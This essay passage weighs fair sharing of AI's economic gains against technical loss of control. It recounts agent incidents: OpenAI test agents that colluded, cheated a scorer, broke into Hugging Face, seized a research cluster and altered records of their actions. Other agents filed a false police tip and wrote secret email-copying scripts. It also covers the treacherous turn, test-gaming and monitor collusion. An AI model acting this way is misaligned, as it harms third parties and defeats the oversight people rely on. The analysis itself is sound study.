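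Sanders made a much more radical proposal in June. Under his bill, any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, their chips or advanced robots would issue the government enough new shares to own half the company, halving existing shareholders' stakes. The president would choose seven commissioners from congressional leaders' lists. The commissioners would appoint directors to each company's board, and those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit.

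The bill promises citizens less than its publicity suggests. It authorises an annual payout of 5 per cent of the fund's value but leaves Congress to decide how to divide this between cheques and services. No payout may require the fund to sell shares, so the companies would have to pay the government about $350 billion a year in dividends. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline mistakes a yearly payment for a monthly one, points out that most businesses people think of as AI companies do not yet make a profit. It also argues that the tax would probably reduce the valuations on which the $7 trillion estimate depends.

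The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would get the shares free, so it would have no investment to lose, but if share prices halved, the payout would too. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law under the Republicans. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may help the bill, but Trump can still veto it.

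The laboratories support sharing in principle. In an April policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Claw Times reports that the paper also favours shifting taxes from labour to capital and subsidising a four-day week. Amodei has written that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a UBI. But AP reports that Sanders and Altman remained far apart on how large the public's stake should be. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of them would have a reason to protect them.

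The companies' motives matter less than what they would bind themselves to do. Endorsing a tax costs a company nothing until a legislature passes it. A windfall clause that stated a threshold and a share, with an outside body to enforce it, would be more convincing, and a company could sign one without waiting for Congress.

California came closest to official action on capital stakes. In May Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to explore "universal basic capital concepts", as the Office of the Governor of California (2026) described it. The State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), the order itself, does not contain that phrase. Newsom gave agencies 180 days, until 17 November, to review ways of compensating displaced workers, including with shares. He also asked for advice by 15 October on directing part of AI companies' revenue to uses of AI that benefit the public, and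 told officials to look for ways to help employees own their companies. The order provides no payments and creates no enforceable rights.

Its first public result was a dashboard that tracks job losses linked to AI, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced in June. In November Newsom published a panel's recommendations on AI, but these mostly concerned safety (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The recommendation closest to sharing the gains was a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, which would fund public computing. California already has a small capital scheme, CalKIDS, which invests up to $1,500 for each child, but a 5 per cent return on $1,500 would be $75 a year.

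Californians also rejected a one-time tax on billionaires in November that would have paid for state health programmes, according to KFF's *Proposed Executive Action to Restore Health Coverage for Immigrants in California*. This is some evidence against Khosla's view that voters will make the owners share, because billionaires are a tiny minority in California. But the measure was not about AI, the incoming Democratic governor did not support it, and some voters may have feared that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their other taxes.

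So far, governments have mostly studied the problem. That is only weak evidence that they will refuse to share the gains, because AI has not yet caused the mass unemployment that the schemes are meant to address. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that income taxes, welfare states and value added taxes all arose in response to major economic changes, sometimes after a delay.

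### Countries without an AI company

All the American proposals would pay Americans. If Sanders's fund paid its $350 billion to everyone in the world instead, each person would get about $43 a year. That would still help the poorest, but American voters would have to give up $1,000 each.

A country that hosts no leading AI company can still tax what its people spend on AI. Kenya, for example, could charge value added tax on chatbot subscriptions even if the company is based abroad. This would raise revenue, but Kenyans would pay most of it through higher prices. The tax would capture some of the foreign company's profit only if the company cut its price to keep its customers.

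Countries that host data centres have a little more to bargain with, because they control land, water and electricity. Malaysia already sets conditions for foreign AI investors. Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that Google, which is investing $15 billion there, has agreed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply and to train 1,000 Malaysians in AI. The water spending is about 1 per cent of the investment, and the data centres may need some of the water themselves. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has told two ministries to study a national AI wealth fund like the one Sanders proposes. Funding it would be the hard part, because Malaysia's AI industry belongs largely to foreigners, and the government has not explained where the money would come from.

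Another approach is for people all over the world to own the companies. Bostrom (2025) proposes "open global investment", in which corporations develop AGI under a government's supervision, encourage wide international shareholding and give shareholders better protection against expropriation. A foreign pension fund would then have a legal claim on the profits without a treaty. Governments could start now, since Norway's fund already owns shares around the world. However, investors have to buy the shares, and the poorest countries have the least to spend. Bostrom's protection against expropriation would also conflict with a plan like Sanders's, which would halve the stake of a Malaysian pension fund along with everyone else's.

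Pangoal argues that countries with little AI industry should get a share of foreign AI companies' profits because their people supply data and labour. The claim has some moral force, since companies train their models on text from around the world. It carries less weight in a negotiation, because the companies already have most of that text and a poor country cannot take it back.

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, worries more about power than about income. In The Korea Times, he argues that a UBI may not be enough, because a few mega-billionaires who controlled AGI could dominate everyone else, including today's millionaires. He proposes a "universal basic share", which would cap how much of the world's wealth any person or small group could hold. He does not say how high the cap should be or who would enforce it, and a government would still have to decide who gets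 the wealth above it. Pangoal describes a milder version, in which successful entrepreneurs keep control of their companies but any income above a ceiling goes to a public fund. That would share the money but leave in place the concentrated power that Basu fears.

A limit on wealth would work only if nearly every country enforced it, because the rich could move to a country that didn't. Taxes on AI companies have the same problem. Suppose two countries each collect 10 from a company by taxing it at the same rate. If one cuts its rate by a fifth and the company moves all its profits there, that country collects 16 and the other collects nothing. Each country has a reason to undercut the other. If both cut their rates by a fifth, each collects only 8. An agreement not to undercut would leave both better off, but a third country could profit by staying out of it. The United States and China,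 which host the leading companies, would also have to sign, but they have the most revenue to lose and the strongest reason to let their companies reinvest it.

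## Why might technical failure deserve equal weight?

Every scheme for sharing AI's gains assumes that somebody can collect them. A government can tax an AI company, and a public fund can own half its shares, but these measures are worth something only while people at the company can control its machines. If they lost control, the machines' legal owners would be as helpless as everyone else. People who give technical failure equal weight think this could happen by accident, even at a well-meaning company in a country that shared its income fairly.

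### How people could lose control

Developers train an AI system by giving it tasks, scoring what it does, and automatically adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They do not set its goal directly, as someone sets a thermostat. Because training selects behaviour, the system may acquire any goal that happens to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known early case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

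In that case the developers rewarded the wrong thing, but a subtler problem can arise even if they reward the right one. A robot that trains only in buildings where the exit is on the right may learn to turn right instead of to find the exit. Its developers cannot tell which it has learned until they put it in a building where the exit is somewhere else.

A wrong goal matters more if the system seeks power to achieve it. Nick Bostrom made this part of the argument famous in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and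 then much of the universe, into paperclips. It kills people because they are in the way and made of material it can use, not because it hates them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a capable AI need not seek power, because whether extra resources help it depends on its objective and the constraints around it. For example, a system that can finish its task in an hour with the tools it already has would gain little by acquiring more.

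Bostrom argues that testing might not catch a dangerous system. While a system is weaker than its overseers, it does best by cooperating, whatever its goal, because they would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. It would behave differently only once it was strong enough that they could not stop it, a change he calls the "treacherous turn".

If Bostrom is right, passing a test may be weak evidence of safety. A training method might, for example, give one system in ten a harmful goal. If harmful systems fail the test 90 per cent of the time and safe ones always pass, a system that passes has only about a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. But if harmful systems can recognise the test and always pass it, the chance is still 10 per cent.

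The last step is that a system with a harmful goal becomes too powerful to correct. From then on the AI would control the wealth it produced, and elections, taxes and shareholdings would no longer matter. A society can share the gains from AI only if it controls them, and even then sharing is not guaranteed, because a small group could use AI to stage a coup.

### The strongest version

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

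People who worry about technical failure make two main arguments. The first is that the goals training produces would almost never include human welfare. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. The second is that developers will get only one attempt. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

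The comparison with evolution shows that selecting hard for one thing can produce a creature that wants something else. It is much weaker evidence of how far those wants will be from what was selected for, since most people still love their children. Developers can also inspect a system, change its training and start again, which evolution could not do. The claim that developers get only one attempt is strongest if capability rises suddenly. If it rises gradually, they may first see many smaller failures that they can learn from.

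In Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak finds the scenario in *AI 2027* much more realistic than the escape of Sable, Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional AI, because it relies less on a sudden jump. In *AI 2027*, each model helps build and align the next, until a badly misaligned model deliberately makes its successor worse. Barak thinks developers would see warning signs along the way.

Technical failure could deserve equal weight even if its probability is far below the near certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares assign it. If each of the four conditions for loss of control listed earlier had only a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent, which is very high for something that could kill everyone.

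### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Until July 2026, the evidence for these steps came mostly from games and staged experiments. That month, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through a long task by themselves. Each agent had to break into a program in a specified way and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for developers.

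Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its agents were involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

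The agents were trying to cheat in a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without the attack.

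Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions, but more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board at the time joined in. OpenAI reports that when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some agents gave up their chance of passing the test by running risky experiments whose results could help only the others.

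People stopped the agents, but slowly. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious it was. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrative control of a research cluster. An alarm alerted the company on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had set up the board.

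In November the computer scientist Stuart Russell called these events a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" to describe when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of the agents for several days. The loss was temporary because the company could still shut them down once it knew what they were doing.

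### Other incidents in 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests caught the fault before public release, though the model had not hidden it.

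On 9 October Anthropic said that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and obtained data from a state website without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). A week later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company classed two new incidents as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them for months.

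On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a safety measure caused the fault, which is the kind of accident to expect when training shapes a model's behaviour without determining its goals.

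The public record of AI incidents is incomplete. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI knew about the incident but chose not to publish it, saying it resembled cases the company had already shared.

Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The count cannot show how often agents cause such harm, because nobody knows how many ran without trouble or how many failures were never disclosed.

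### How much of the argument the incidents support

The incidents are strong evidence that training can produce behaviour developers do not want. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack, it found that attempts to probe beyond the limits of the task had become more frequent, and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased.

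The agents' behavior gives partial support to instrumental convergence. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, though they did not check the results in detail. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 66 in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. The interest in infrastructure and credentials fits Bostrom's argument, because both are useful for almost any goal. But he also predicted that systems would protect their own continued operation, and some of these agents gave theirs up. Their project continued after they stopped, because agents that were about to finish passed their notes to others with more time left.

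The attack is weaker evidence that systems behave well in tests and badly afterwards, because these agents misbehaved during a test and described doing so in their written reasoning. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' dataset showed an interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small alterations. But the agents aimed to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, says they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is reassuring about their motives but less so about future systems, since a person checking an agent's work may rely on the same records.

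Nothing in the investigation shows a lasting goal of taking power. An agent that had directed much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the program it had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. A system that valued power for its own sake would very likely have stayed interested in another company's servers.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence for one stage of a disaster as evidence for the rest. In their outline, dangerous behaviour must have real effects, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, and cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe from which people fail to recover. The July attack had real effects and spread through another company's systems before people stopped it, but it is little evidence about the later stages.

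Still, an AI system could cause a disaster without aiming to gain power. If agents react to an impossible task by breaking into other people's computers, letting them run an electrical grid or a bank would be dangerous.

### Replies from the laboratories

Barak, who works at both OpenAI and Harvard, argues that current models fail in a milder way than the loss-of-control argument requires. He calls this "bounded misalignment". A model may misunderstand a task, take a dishonest shortcut or break obvious rules to finish it, but it does not secretly pursue an unrelated aim while appearing to do the task. Barak adds that models are already capable of long-term planning. One refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning took up 125 pages.

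If he is right, developers can use AI to monitor AI. An agent and its monitor would not conspire, because they would have different tasks and no secret aim in common. Adding monitors would then catch more failures. If three monitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing a plot, all three would miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. Adding monitors would not help if they were willing to join the plot.

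Barak published his essay on 13 July, the day Hugging Face locked the agents out and six days before the alarm that led his own company to uncover the attack. The attack fits part of his description, because the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given. But agents with different tasks, running on two different models, worked together on a project that no person had assigned, and some put that project ahead of their own tasks. The attack does not refute Barak, because none of the agents was acting as a monitor and they all had a reason to fool the same scorer. But the attack does make it riskier to assume that monitors will stay independent.

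Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or more. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Barak says in a note that he has not defined bounded misalignment precisely or shown that it is the main kind in current models, and that it may not last as models improve. He also thinks it could do great harm once AI helps to build its own successors. Misalignment would then probably grow or shrink over time, because staying exactly level would be a coincidence. After ten generations of models, about a third of it would remain if it shrank by 10 per cent with each generation, and there would be 2.6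 times as much if it grew by 10 per cent.

Barak is optimistic that developers can shrink it with enough effort and investment. It grew during the training run that OpenAI examined, but one run does not establish a trend, and the company says it is now using much more computing power for monitoring.

Anthropic's reply concerns one model, Claude Opus 5.5, whose risk from misalignment it rated as "low" in September 2026. The company knows the model better than any outsider, but it has a commercial interest in the rating. Low risks also add up over successive models, and if each of thirty had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 26 per cent. The rating depends partly on how the model behaves when tested, so it would be least reliable for a model that could recognise a test.

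### Would a superintelligence spare people?

In a different reply, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) grants that a superintelligence might be misaligned and far stronger than people, but denies that it would therefore destroy them. He imagines one that cares only about making paperclips and must buy or steal zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the superintelligence does better to buy the zinc. Thompson then removes humanity's advantages from the example one at a time.

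Suppose the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move to a rival that takes less, so one that takes everything loses its future income. Now suppose that it has no rivals. It is then like a secure dictator, who collects more over the years by taxing people than by ruining them. In both cases it takes only part of what people have if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

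where S is what it gets by seizing everything this year, T is what it could take every year without driving people away or discouraging them from working, and s is what it would get each year after a seizure. Its patience is δ, the value it puts today on one unit of zinc that it will receive next year.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He therefore criticises some researchers' proposal to make AI safer by having it care only about the near future. Such an AI would have less reason to seek power, but Thompson warns that if it became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to plunder.

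In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this idea from a study of bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence is impatient.

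This usefully corrects the idea that power and misalignment automatically lead to extinction. But the model assumes that T is larger than s, so that taxing people yields more each year than what remains after robbing them. The table uses invented figures to show how much the result depends on this assumption.

| | Seize everything (S) | Tax each year (T) | Each year after seizure (s) | Patience needed to choose tax (δ) |
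|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people can produce the zinc | 100 | 40 | 10 | At least 0.67 |
| Seizure also brings valuable land and materials | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | At least 0.97 |
| Robots then use the land better than people did | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | No amount is enough |

With the figures in the first row, the superintelligence would tax people if it valued next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. With the figures in the third row, it would not spare people however much it valued future zinc, because the robots would produce more every year than the tax would bring in.

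Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence were better than people at everything, it might leave zinc to them and spend its time on harder problems. That explains why both sides could gain from trade, but not why the stronger side would leave people land and energy that it could use to run more machines. In Restrepo's model, people's work is worth no more than the computing power that could replace it, which suggests that people might produce less than the resources they live on are worth to the AI.

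Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that harms people only as a side effect, the way a factory pollutes a river. He suggests that people might pay the superintelligence to do less damage. But if it needs nothing from them, it is hard to see what they could offer.

Rivalry between superintelligences might also fail to protect people. Thompson accepts that people would have nowhere to go if the superintelligences cooperated. OpenAI's agents began cooperating within hours of finding the message board, but they had similar aims and were not competing for anything.

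Some outcomes that Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe would still be terrible. He accepts that his reasoning about the secure dictator also applies to slavery, where a patient AI would provide food, health care and education if these made people more productive. People would survive, but they would not decide how to divide what they produced. If they could never escape, this would probably be an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense.

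## Can social choice and technical failure be told apart?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because training had reinforced that kind of behaviour, and they carried on for days because the company was slow to notice. To say which was the main cause, we have to decide what "main" means, which is difficult because the harm depended on both.

### A race between two laboratories

Two laboratories are racing to build advanced AI. Each can test its system thoroughly or skip the tests to save time. Winning is worth 100, but in a catastrophe each laboratory loses 100 and neither gets the prize. If both test, they are equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If only one skips, it wins 90 per cent of the races that end safely, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 10 per cent. If both skip, they are again equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is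 18 per cent.

When both test, each has an expected payoff of 47, which is 0.98 × 50 from the prize minus 0.02 × 100 for the risk of catastrophe. The table gives the other payoffs and the effects of two possible remedies.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoffs | Payoffs with a penalty of 30 for skipping | Payoffs if a new method holds the risk at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 2% | 47 each | 47 each | 47 each |
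| One skips | 10% | Skipper 71, tester −1 | Skipper 41, tester −1 | Skipper 86, tester 8 |
| Both skip | 18% | 23 each | −7 each | 47 each |

Without a remedy, each laboratory does better by 24 if it skips testing, whatever its rival does. It gets 71 instead of 47 if the rival tests, and 23 instead of −1 if the rival skips. Both therefore skip, and each gets 23 when it could have had 47 if both had tested.

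Any penalty above 24 makes both laboratories test again. In the third column nobody skips testing, so nobody incurs the penalty, and the risk falls to 2 per cent. Under the technical remedy, both laboratories still gain by skipping tests, so they skip them, but skipping no longer does any harm.

Either remedy alone cuts the risk by 16 percentage points. A lawyer could attribute all 16 points of extra risk to the missing penalty, and an engineer could attribute them all to the missing method. Both would be right, but their shares add up to 32 points, twice the actual extra risk. Assigning 8 points to each cause would make the total correct, but it would not show which remedy was cheaper or easier to get.

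The remedies also depend on each other. A regulator must be able to detect skipped tests before it can punish a laboratory for them. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed 48. The new method helps only if laboratories use it, and if it slowed them down as much as testing does, they would have the same reason to skip it.

### What "mainly" can mean

People usually blame whatever seems abnormal. They blame a house fire on a dropped cigarette, not on the oxygen in the room, although the fire needed both. Someone who takes competition for granted will blame the outcome of the race on the lack of a safe method, while someone who takes unreliable AI for granted will blame the lack of regulation. They may agree on every fact and disagree only about what they expect to stay the same.

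"Mainly" makes more sense as a claim about many possible futures. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways for advanced AI to turn out badly. In 30, only different political decisions would have helped, because the AI was obedient and its owners kept everything. In 20, only better technology would have helped, because everyone took all the precautions they knew. In 40, as in the race, either would have been enough. In the last 10, both would have been necessary.

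Political remedies alone would then have prevented 70 of the 100 disasters, and technical remedies alone 60. One writer could say that most AI disasters would be failures of social choice, another could say that most would be technical failures, and both would be right. They would disagree only if they compared the disasters that just one kind of remedy could have prevented. In this example, 30 of those had only a political remedy and 20 had only a technical one, but nobody knows the real figures.

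### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents, which are roughly technical failures. They say both labels describe only the last step in a chain of causes.

Social choice and technical failure were hard to tell apart in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Better engineers might have helped, and so might less pressure on them.

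Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives around a technology. Those incentives can make AI more dangerous, as they did at Uber. AI can also make other things more dangerous by changing incentives. For example, if AI helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second country might be tempted to strike first in a crisis, before it lost the missiles. A war could then start without any AI system malfunctioning or firing a weapon.

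They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. They think that in many cases changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. That is only partly true of the race, where one laboratory that decided to test would cut the risk from 18 to 10 per cent. It would be much closer to true in a race among twenty laboratories.

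Under the definitions given at the start, the Uber crash was both a technical failure, because the car did something its developers did not intend, and the result of a social choice, because the firm's staff had decided to disable the brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, allows for this kind of overlap by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural. It is also hard to sort disasters by whether they came mostly from incompetence (accident), malice (misuse) or incentives (structural), because, as one of the post's writers says in the comments, it is "pretty unclear what 'mostly' means".

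The same discussion suggests borrowing a legal scale that runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. This scale fits the race better, because the laboratories do not want a catastrophe but know that skipping tests makes one more likely, which makes them reckless.

However, the scale measures blame rather than cause. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Calling the race structural could therefore excuse laboratories that knew what they were doing.

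### Sorting by accountability or by speed

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify society-wide risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. Five of their six types concern what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology served those intentions. The other, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm for which no one is primarily responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage.

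In another story, software that advises managers gradually takes over their jobs, and companies that keep human staff fail because they cannot match the prices of automated rivals. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until this "production web" can run without anyone else. At first most people live better. But the software has learned its aims by copying the decisions of business leaders, so it pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Auditors cannot follow what it does, and even board members cannot tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time farmland and drinking water are running out, people depend on the production web for their basic needs and cannot easily shut it down.

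The story begins with competition between firms, but it also involves technical failure, because the boards can no longer get the software to do what they want. Critch and Russell's categories are useful for deciding whom to regulate, but they do not separate social choice from technical failure either.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts disasters by how they unfold. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, including manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and job losses, weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. People usually class these smaller harms as ethical or social.

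Suppose a society collapses only if its courts, banks, press, elections and power supply all fail in the same crisis. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all five fail in one crisis out of 100,000. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50 per cent, all five fail in one crisis out of 32. People would probably blame the last crisis, though it might be no worse than earlier ones that did little damage.

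This is a good reason not to dismiss social harms as minor, but accumulative risk is not the same as social choice. A coup carried out with obedient AI would be decisive and entirely social, while a long series of software faults that destroyed trust in hospitals and banks would be accumulative and largely technical.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that people could lose their influence even if AI systems work as intended. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people. Businesses need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas that ruin everyone who believes them tend to die out. If AI can replace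 people in these roles, this dependence disappears and people become less able to steer these systems.

In the economy, competition would drive the change, because firms that waited for human approval would lose business to firms that let AI decide at once. The change might begin before AI could do the work. If employers and students expected AI to take over accountancy, fewer people would train as accountants, and firms would need AI more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are cheaper but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence even if every job still had a person in it.

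Governments would need citizens less, for the reasons behind the intelligence curse. Governments would also have reasons to let AI draft and interpret laws, which might become too complex for anyone to follow without another AI. Elections could continue while politicians passed bills they did not understand. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that people could keep formal authority, and even grow richer, after losing any real influence. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them.

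Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it was an early case of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. If AI systems could keep a harmful ideology alive, it would no longer die out when it ruined its human followers.

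Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to rescue a failing economy can shift the problem to the government. If AI eliminated wages and the government paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. If the government protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read.

Competition between institutions could push people out of every important decision even if every AI did exactly as instructed, with a bank's AI serving the bank and a ministry's AI serving the ministry. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

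### Objections

In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, several readers argue that people with aligned AI could ask it what was going to happen and how to stop it. Another replies that an AI which follows people's preferences will not make them wiser, since many people prefer not to think about uncomfortable things. The race is a harder problem. A perfectly loyal AI adviser would tell its laboratory to skip the tests, because skipping is better by 24 whatever the rival does. It might also suggest that both laboratories agree to a penalty for skipping, and AI could help to draft and monitor that agreement, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

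A stronger objection, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin put to David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, is that if people own all the AI systems, they will receive the income from them. A LessWrong commenter similarly asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. One of the co-authors answers that shareholders and even chief executives often have little idea what their companies are doing. That is true, but uninformed shareholders still receive dividends. The objection casts real doubt on the idea that all of humanity would lose its influence. But people who own nothing would find little reassurance in it, and if the owners did keep control, the result would be the self-inflicted dystopia of an overclass and an underclass.

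Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who warned about AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. A coup or an AI takeover might not become obvious until too late, whereas people could study gradual disempowerment as it developed and use AI to help address it. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because it might govern better than selfish or incompetent officials. His point about time is persuasive for the early stages, but it would fail if people lost the means to respond before they agreed there was a problem, as happens in the production web scenario.

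Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios leave out resistance. He complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that worsens the decline but none that would slow it, as if people would watch it happen. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their institutions differ. Serious conflict might start before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail.

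He is probably right that a smooth, worldwide decline is unlikely. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work while employers need the strikers. Differences between countries might not help either, if the countries that kept people in charge fell behind those that didn't.

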